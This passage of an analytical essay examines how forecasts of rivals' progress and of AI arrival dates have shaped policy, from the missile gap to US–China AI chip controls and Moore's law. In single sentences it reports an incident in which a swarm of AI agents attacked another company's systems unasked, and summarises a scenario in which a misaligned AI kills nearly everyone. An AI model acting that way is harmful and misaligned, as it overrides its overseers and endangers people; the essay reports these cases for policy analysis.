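Kennedy worried that other countries would believe the campaign speeches. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, gave a speech describing America's nuclear strength. Kennedy had edited it line by line, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. The speech corrected the public record, but it also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. A year later, Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think that one aim was to make up cheaply for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs.

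McNamara came to believe that the American surplus of missiles eventually provoked a huge Soviet build-up. The Soviets had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers in October 1963 and more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. If he was right, the mistaken forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles helped cause the build-up that brought the Soviet force to that size several years later than predicted.

The evidence for this is weak, because the Soviets might have built the missiles anyway. The September 1961 estimate already assumed that they wanted several hundred as soon as they could build them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the idea of an arms race driven by action and reaction as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, observed that the Soviets kept building whether the United States sped up or slowed down.

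### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981, the Japanese government presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations. The ten-year project began in 1982. Its computers ran many processors in parallel and used logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them.

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take the lead in AI and, through it, in the whole computer industry. They urged the United States to respond with its own national effort. Both their forecast and the Japanese plan it was based on were public from the start.

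Four large programmes are usually described as responses:

| Programme | Who ran it | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | $1 billion |
| MCC, from 1982 | A consortium of American companies | More than $50 million a year |
| Alvey, from 1983 | The British government and industry | £350 million, including £200 million of public money |
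| ESPRIT, first phase from 1984 | The European Community and industry | 1.5 billion ecus (the Community's unit of account), half of it public |

The Japanese government spent a little over $400 million on its project, and the responses to it together cost several times as much. However, much of the European money went to microelectronics and office systems rather than AI.

The book can't have caused most of this spending. The companies founded MCC in 1982, the British committee behind Alvey reported the same year, and European officials were already planning ESPRIT, although its first phase didn't start until 1984. Japan's announcement and its success in memory chips, which had worried Western companies for years, are more likely triggers for these three programmes. In their history of Strategic Computing, Roland and Shiman (2002) show that DARPA also had its own reasons for wanting the programme.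 The Japanese threat helped the agency sell it to Congress.

By 1992, Japan's researchers had built working parallel computers, but companies had little use for them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialized machines offered only a small advantage, and few programmers wanted to switch to logic programming. The government offered the project's software free to anyone.

Strategic Computing missed its main AI goals too. The promised self-driving military vehicle and automated assistant for fighter pilots never became usable products, and in the late 1980s DARPA moved money from AI toward faster computers. The American lead in the 1990s came far more from personal computers, software and the internet than from any AI work by MCC or Strategic Computing.

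### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a very powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Allied scientists knew little about German progress after that, but they assumed that physicists as good as Werner Heisenberg would use their early start well. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who led American plutonium research, feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

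The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Nobody published an estimate of Germany's lead, and few members of Congress knew what the money was for.

Germany had no comparable project. By early 1942, its army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, funded only modest research. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

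In November 1944, American investigators captured scientific papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon after the discovery because that reason had gone. Almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had other justifications, including the war with Japan and the money already spent, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

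### Self-defeating or simply wrong

In all three cases, an alarming belief about a rival led to a large government programme, and the rival never took the expected lead. The programme may have prevented that lead, or the forecast might have been wrong even without it.

The rival's own progress is better evidence of whether a forecast was self-defeating than the final gap is. If the Soviet Union had deployed 150 ICBMs by mid-1961, as the CIA expected, and the United States had then overtaken it, the forecast of a lasting Soviet lead would have been self-defeating. But the Soviet Union had only four, and American missile production can't explain why it had so few.

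A government's response can also slow the rival, but its effect depends on whether the rival has already made its key decisions. Norwegian commandos and Allied bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water for Germany's reactor experiments. The attacks slowed German research, but the first successful one came in February 1943, about a year after the German army had given up on a bomb. Japan chose logic programming for its Fifth Generation computer project before any Western programme had been set up in response.

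The missile's size and awkwardness are enough to explain why the Soviets built so few. They may have made that decision in 1958, after the American response to Sputnik had begun, but there is no sign that American spending influenced it.

These cases overrepresent false alarms, because historians take more interest in a false alarm that led to a huge programme than in an accurate estimate. Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, about four years before the date the CIA considered most likely. In October 1963, American analysts expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969, which was also too few.

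### What publication added

The Manhattan Project shows that fear of a rival can start a crash programme, and that the programme can continue after the fear has gone, without any published estimate of the rival's progress. In the case of the missile gap, publication made the estimates politically difficult to correct. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Roosevelt's advisers had made no public claims about Germany to retract.

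Publicity also brings in more participants. Anyone could read about Japan's plans, whereas only governments with access to secret intelligence could react to a possible German bomb. Companies, universities and several European governments started projects in response to Japan. The American consortium led Congress to reduce the antitrust risk for companies that do research together in 1984, and the law remained in force after the Japanese project ended. ESPRIT also continued until 1998, six years after Japan's results removed one of the original reasons for it.

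Open budgets can be easier to cut, though. The British government declined to fund a full successor to Alvey, and DARPA had to defend its AI spending to Congress year after year. The missile budget was also public, but it had the Air Force's support and followed a campaign promise.

How a rival responds depends on what it can find out about the other side. German physicists knew so little about the Manhattan Project that they thought they were ahead. British intelligence secretly recorded ten of them in captivity in August 1945, and some at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Germany therefore never sped up in response to the American project. The Soviet Union did learn about the project from its spies, and used what they stole to build its own bomb sooner. In the missile case, Khrushchev could learn without spies that the United States was ahead, because Gilpatric had announced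 it in a speech.

The missile gap is also hard to classify as either a bandwagon or an underdog effect. Americans tried harder because they thought they were behind, as underdogs do, but their country was already ahead, so the extra effort widened its lead. The effect of a published lead estimate on the gap thus depends on who is actually ahead as well as on who readers think is ahead.

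## How estimates of the American lead over China enter policy

Anyone can check whether an estimate of the American lead in AI came before the government decision that people connect with it. But a decision that follows an alarming estimate may still have other causes. The estimate probably mattered if officials had not wanted the policy before, or if they changed the policy when the figures changed. Few American decisions since 2025 meet either condition.

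### DeepSeek R1 and the orders that came before it

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety reporting the same day, and on January 23 he told officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the idea of a race with China is at the center of this deregulation. But R1 can't have caused the deregulation, because the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, and R1 didn't alarm investors until a week after its release.

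On January 27, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for the American technology sector and said the country had to be "laser-focused" on winning, as Turkel recounts in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. Supporters of tighter limits on chip exports also cited R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for "strong export controls" in a Wall Street Journal article he wrote with a co-author (Amodei, 2025), published on January 6, two weeks before R1's release. In an essay at the end of the month, which readers discussed on LessWrong under the title *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older and argued that this made the controls more important.

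The decision R1 is most likely to have caused is the government's April 2025 requirement of a license for sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Officials had considered this under Biden, so R1 may only have brought it forward. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and the commerce secretary linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

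### The race as an argument against regulation

In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan called "Winning the Race", which set "dominance in this global race" as its main goal and called for less red tape. Most experts then thought the American lead was at most a couple of years and perhaps only months, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and estimates that varied this much are unlikely to have determined it.

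Members of Congress used the race with China to argue against state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand", and Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. But he voted to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his order again described a race with adversaries.

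None of the politicians and lobbyists whom Arbel and Tokson quote gave a figure for the lead. Their argument is about as strong whether the lead is three months or two years, so a better estimate would probably not have changed their minds.

It is hard to say whether estimates of the American lead would change voters' minds. Zhang and Dafoe tested a related question with 2,000 Americans in 2018 (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). They showed different groups of participants a nationalist message about AI, a warning about the risks of an arms race with China, or a message about common humanity. Everyone then rated two policies, one to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and the other to cooperate with China even at the expense of some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and many saw no conflict between them. Only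 those who had read about the risks of an arms race clearly preferred cooperation.

Participants in that experiment didn't learn how close China was, and they answered questions about military spending and cooperation rather than rules for AI companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, covered regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so people in the two leading countries were not unusually worried that rules would hold them back. People who thought AI was very risky supported regulation more, while political ideology made no clear difference. The survey also included an experiment, but it compared ways of designing the rules. To test whether lead estimates matter, a researcher could tell one random group that the lead is three months and another that it is two years, then ask both about the same safety law.

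### The month of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 produced a burst of proposals in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks for the first time". (Most of the estimates made since then have been longer.)

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*, collected reactions to Kimi K3 on July 17. David Sacks, Vinod Khosla and Gary Marcus each returned to a cause he had championed for years. Sacks, the adviser in the title, warned against American regulation. Khosla, an investor, blamed immigration policy. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars and wanted Congress to investigate.

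K3 revived an effort by some officials to keep Chinese models out of the United States through what amounted to a ban on foreign open-source models, according to an Axios report that Zhang (2026) relayed in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By July 28 the idea had started a debate in Silicon Valley, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. A commentary, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), objected that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, because developers everywhere else would keep using the models, and that it could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. The proposal predates K3, which affected its timing and probably won it support.

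On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If Kratsios was right, K3's high scores were partly evidence of weak enforcement and were less informative about how far China could get by itself. Officials had worried about this for months. They were already examining whether Chinese companies obtained chips through foreign subsidiaries, and had reaffirmed in May the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

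### Chip controls and the lead

The American government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has loosened the rules as well as tightened them:

| Date | Decision | Lead estimates from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips | 3 years or more |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide | 7 to 10 months |
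| May–July 2025 | Government drops the Diffusion Rule and allows H20 sales again | Months to 2 years |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 | 7 months (average since 2023) |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | 6 to 9 months |

Estimates of the American lead changed most between 2022 and 2025. Since then the estimates have overlapped, while policy has gone from strict to loose and back. The estimated lead also differed greatly from one major set of controls to the next. Other pressures explain the changes in policy better. The government dropped the Diffusion Rule after protests from companies and allied countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

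Supporters of export controls base their case on chips rather than model leaderboards. David Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic had told senators that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor that America could control. In a paper about the year 2028, Anthropic describes a large American lead in computing power and a closer contest in models, and concludes that America mainly has to avoid helping China catch up. On this view, controls are justified whether the lead is wide and worth protecting or narrow and in danger.

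Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales because of US export controls on AI chips, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. A narrow American lead seems to support Huang, since China came close despite the controls. Supporters of the controls can answer that China would have come closer without them. Estimates of the lead can't settle this, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls.

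Statements from Chinese companies are more useful. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In 2025 a Tencent executive said that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate, since blaming the controls gives them an excuse for being behind. Still, it would be odd for them to mention chips so consistently if the controls made no difference.

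### The November rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could often rent one in a foreign data center. A new rule requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in or owned from China. The limit is about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

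The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives no figure for the American lead. The bureau says it issued the rule because remote computing let companies get around existing restrictions. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), connected the rule with an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

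K3 may have helped by giving officials a prominent example of the problem. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand, which is one of the five countries. But the measured gap between American and Chinese models was growing by November, so if fear of losing the lead had been the main reason for the rule, the case for it should have been weaker than in July.

Whatever its cause, the rule could change the gap. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centers. If news of a narrow lead contributed to the rule, that news would then have helped to widen the lead, even without the leader getting any faster. In the longer run, the rule could also give Chinese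 chipmakers more customers, as Huang warned.

### Six months at the Trump–Xi summit

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, when most American experts put the US lead at around six months. Slowing AI down was already a public issue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had just proposed a plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He gave two reasons, neither of which depends on who is ahead: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

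The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the American and Chinese governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development in their talks. It conceded that this might look like "a fool’s errand". Trump saw less need for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

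The result was close to that prediction. The governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and planned another exchange for November. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, but neither side announced a limit on the pace of development. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained the difficulty in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026): both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said how much AI matters to them in global competition.

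Lead estimates probably had little influence on the incident channel, because it would be useful whether the gap was one month or three years. They mattered more in the debate over whether to go further, where people drew three different conclusions from a narrow lead.

One proposal was to keep developing AI at full speed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that winning was what mattered. With a six-month American lead, a slowdown of more than six months would put China in front unless China slowed down too.

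*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing AI development and protecting the American lead by other means. It combines safety talks with China with "holding the line on export controls". The controls are meant to slow China enough that American companies can be careful without losing the lead. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, since China would be negotiating with a country that was trying to hold it back.

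The third conclusion was that America needs a deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead. If the work took three extra years, a six-month lead would cover only a sixth of that time without a deal. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, Lifland would have America continue as slowly as it could without losing.

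These three positions rely on the same estimate of the lead but differ about how dangerous AI is, how long safety work will take and whether China would keep an agreement. A more accurate estimate wouldn't resolve these disagreements, though a very different one might. With a five-year lead, for example, America could take Lifland's three years without needing any other country to agree.

How much a delay reduces a lead also depends on the kind of delay. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, during which its other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. By this estimate, critics who subtract six weeks from America's lead and supporters who count six weeks of extra safety both overstate the postponement's effect.

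The Harvard Crimson reported that Jake Sullivan, who gave the six-month estimate at Harvard shortly after the summit, didn't think China was ready for an agreement on pacing but expected the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. China's reluctance would be understandable, because an agreement that slowed both sides equally would leave it behind, and a country that believes it is about to catch up has a reason to wait.

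### What Beijing responds to

China's main AI plans don't follow published estimates of the American lead. In 2017, long before anyone measured the lead in months, the government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has said that China's "Sputnik moment" came earlier, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated top Go players. If he is right, a demonstration of what AI could do had more effect on China's plans than any estimate of who was ahead.

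The "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI, such as more than 70% penetration of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April 2026 that both programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. The government could reach such goals even if Chinese models trailed on every leaderboard for years.

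Chinese officials pay attention to American models. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit security flaws, ABC News reported. He was reacting to what the models can do, which would make sense even if China were ahead. China's leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks.

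China's draft export controls of October 2026 look more like a response to a narrowing gap, because a country far behind has little to protect. On July 22, days after K3 appeared, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering such controls and wanted to limit foreign takeovers of technology startups. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer access through websites or apps.

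However, the draft exempts technology already released as open source. It would therefore not restrict the models that brought China close to the top of the leaderboards, and would mainly protect what companies haven't published. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. China may also want something to bargain with. After earlier American chip controls, it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. K3's success may have encouraged officials to think that Chinese AI was worth protecting, but retaliation would explain the draft about as well.

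### Is the race a story that makes itself true?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can discourage cooperation, encourage haste and start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese rush to build superintelligence.

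In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) writes that American AI companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, and that Chinese leaders hear this too. If they believed it, Werner argues, they would have strong reason to catch up, or to stop the Americans by other means. Their efforts would then seem to prove the companies right. Arbel and Tokson compare the process to a security dilemma, in which each country arms to defend itself and the other sees this as a threat.

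They also argue that extending a lead is hard because knowledge spreads to competitors. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up the follower too, leaving the gap about the same.

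The prophecy fulfills itself only if American talk changes American policy and China responds to the talk or the policy. There is good evidence that China responds to policy. Besides restricting metals, it has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and Werner notes that it announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in 2024. But that was the third such fund, and China had wanted its own chip industry since long before the controls. There is much less evidence that it responds to speeches or to estimates of the gap.

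The usual reply is that the rivalry exists regardless of what anyone publishes. American companies have far better chips than Chinese companies, which want to buy them, but the American government won't allow sales of the best ones. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and the Pentagon is doing the same. Arbel and Tokson partly agree. They say an American lead is worth having and acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines, which are much harder to copy than software.

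Two countries can be rivals without racing. The writer Dan Wang expects Chinese companies to follow closely even if an American one builds superintelligence first, and thinks both countries should try to "win the AI future" by using AI throughout their economies. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the answer depends partly on whether AI will be a more important weapon than nuclear bombs. He thinks it also depends on whether America and China are in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or a long contest for advantage, as in the Cold War. Being first to build the atomic bomb mattered a great deal in 1945, but it is less clear that being second, third or fourth mattered as much afterwards.

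The United States and China would compete over chips even if nobody published estimates of who leads, but how much risk each side accepts depends partly on what it believes about the other. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he called military AI a race and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was accepting less care because of what a rival might do, which is the kind of racing that matters for safety. In the remarks that Arbel and Tokson quote, he didn't say how far ahead or behind the United States was.

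## How forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive affect its arrival

Hegseth's argument for haste concerned timing rather than who leads in AI. How much risk is worth accepting for speed depends partly on when the decisive advances will come, which timeline forecasts try to predict.

A forecast that AI will outperform human experts by 2029 gives everyone the same deadline, whereas news that an American company leads is good for some readers and bad for others. The timing forecast should therefore most directly affect the pace of AI development. It can change the gap between the leader and its rivals only if some developers are better able to respond than others.

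### Ten years or three

Suppose a company can spend $50 billion now on a project that will bring in $100 billion when advanced AI arrives, and that it could earn 10% a year on other investments. If AI arrives in T years, the $100 billion is worth 100 / 1.1^T billion today:

| Expected arrival | Value today ($ billion) | Gain after the $50 billion cost ($ billion) | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
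| In 10 years | 38.6 | −11.4 | 7% |
| In 3 years | 75.1 | 25.1 | 26% |

The project is the same in both rows, but the company would reject it with the later date and accept it with the earlier one. The date matters more for equipment that becomes outdated. If the equipment also loses a fifth of its usefulness each year, as computer chips might, the earlier date makes it about nine times as valuable, instead of twice as valuable.

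If a forecast that AI will arrive soon leads companies to spend more, and the spending speeds up research, the forecast helps make itself true. But a company that invests because it expects AI in three years, and has to wait ten, loses money. If many companies made that mistake, investors could become unwilling to pay for the next round, and the early forecast would delay AI. There is some evidence that investors react to forecast dates, since long-term bond yields fell mainly around the model releases when Metaculus forecasts moved earlier.

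A nearer predicted arrival date also makes a small lead look more important. A six-month lead is 5% of ten years but 17% of three, and a follower with less time has fewer chances to catch up. Export controls look more valuable too, because China might build a strong chip industry of its own in ten years but probably not in three.

Many people who expect advanced AI soon also expect it to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), argues in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that even a small lead in time would then become a big gap in capability, because progress would be so fast. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast, a company two months ahead would have a lead equal to 20 months of progress at the old pace. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, suggests in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI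 2027* (2026) that such a company might even buy its competitors' chips, because it could use them so much better.

Vice President JD Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that in AI "six months is a lifetime, 12 months is a generation", according to TheBlaze. He estimated the American lead in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent at 12 months to two years, and warned that the United States might never regain it if China caught up.

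The same deadline strengthens the case for safety work and regulation, but only for measures that can be ready in time. A five-year safety project is useful if AI arrives in ten years but too late if it arrives in three. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that many of the preparations it discusses would come too late under the shortest credible timelines. A forecast that AI will arrive soon may therefore increase total spending on safety while drawing money away from slow, basic research.

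### Moore's law

The best-documented case of a forecast changing the pace of a technology comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that the trend would continue for another decade, from about 60 components to about 60,000. Progress stayed close to his forecast until 1975, when he changed it to a doubling every two years.

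Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, suggests that through the 1980s Moore's law was a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Companies planned around its timetable, which no law of physics required, because they believed that all their competitors would, even if another schedule would have been more profitable without that pressure. Moore said in 1996 that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once the industry accepts it (quoted in Sarma et al.).

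Moore (2006) explains in *Moore's Law at 40* why falling behind was so costly. Chipmakers sold silicon for roughly a billion dollars an acre, whatever was on it. A company with older technology fitted fewer components on each acre, so its chips cost more to make and performed worse.

No chipmaker could keep to the timetable alone, because each new generation needed better machines and materials from many suppliers at the same time. From 1992, American chipmakers and their suppliers published roadmaps that listed the technologies they would need, when each had to be ready and which unsolved problems could delay them all. The 1984 antitrust law that followed Japan's Fifth Generation project had made such cooperation easier.

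The roadmaps' dates were repeatedly too late. The 1994 edition kept the traditional three years between generations, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 edition planned the following generation for two years later. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but the industry ignored it. Moore's explanation is that once companies recognized the three-year pace, they moved to two years to get ahead of the competition, which meant trying to beat the published dates.

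Flamm calculates that the cost of a component falls by 41% a year with a two-year cycle and 30% a year with a three-year cycle. But he doesn't credit the roadmaps with the whole change, because competition from Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers was increasing at the same time. He adds that it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of simply announcing faster targets that suppliers believed.

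Moore's law is also somewhat less accurate than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) finds the praise for it hard to reconcile with its performance. People have quoted it as a doubling every year, every 18 months and every two years, and a forecast will always seem accurate if its users adjust it to fit events.

Moore also had a stake in the forecast. He co-founded Intel in 1968, and according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), he and his associates promoted Moore's law and helped set up the roadmaps partly because Intel depended on other companies to develop the equipment it needed. The article concludes that this strengthened Intel's position and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, so a timetable that sped up the whole industry seems to have helped its leader most.

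### What AI has instead of a roadmap

AI companies have trends they could follow in a similar way. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors decrease as its developer uses more computing power and data, so a company can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) called this measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Two of the project's forecasters, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that task length was doubling about every four months.

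Neither trend includes a date for general AI. To get one, a forecaster has to decide what level would be enough, and the group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), points out that no finite task length might be enough. It prefers to track how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Call this speed-up u. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until u reaches 20 is

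d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

A speed-up of 20 is Kokotajlo's median estimate of the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, a milestone the group calls the automated coder. He estimates that u is now 2 and that d is five months. Other estimates of u give very different results:

| Estimate of the present speed-up | Months until the automated coder, if d is 5 |
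|---|---|
| 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |

METR thinks its own figures are too low, and Kokotajlo suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate their own. Chipmakers, by contrast, could measure their progress directly by counting the components on a chip.

AI also has no body that tells suppliers what to develop and by when, and its leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A capability limit of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026 would be closer to a roadmap, except that companies would agree not to get ahead of it.

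Moore's law had no final generation, so a chipmaker that fell behind could try again with the next one. Forecasts of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) describe something closer to an endpoint, after which the leader may be impossible to catch. If companies believe that, a published arrival date for superintelligence should push them harder than Moore's law pushed chipmakers.

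Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of general AI as "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". In their account, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent but also make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They give no estimate of how strong any of these effects is, and their main example is Moore's law. (Three language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

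The date that people react to also depends on how advanced AI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. A newspaper could use the 2023 survey to report that advanced AI was 24 years away or 93 years away, and with either definition it could report that the date had moved much closer.

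### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two texts did more than any survey to spread the idea that general AI might arrive by 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and training methods and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that automated research might then compress a decade of progress into a year. He wanted the American government to get involved and the United States to keep a safe lead over China.

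Ivanka Trump recommended the essays to her followers that year. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund with the same name as the essays, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Investors were willing to bet on his view of AI, but the fund is weak evidence that the essays sped AI up. Much of its money went into buying existing shares from other investors, which gives the companies no money directly.

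*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents automate most of its research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Meanwhile, China's government "wakes up", brings its AI companies together and steals one of OpenBrain's models. In one of the story's two endings, the two countries keep racing and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to make their AI safe.

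Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and its authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions eventually read it, including Vance. In a May 2025 interview, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, because China might not pause.

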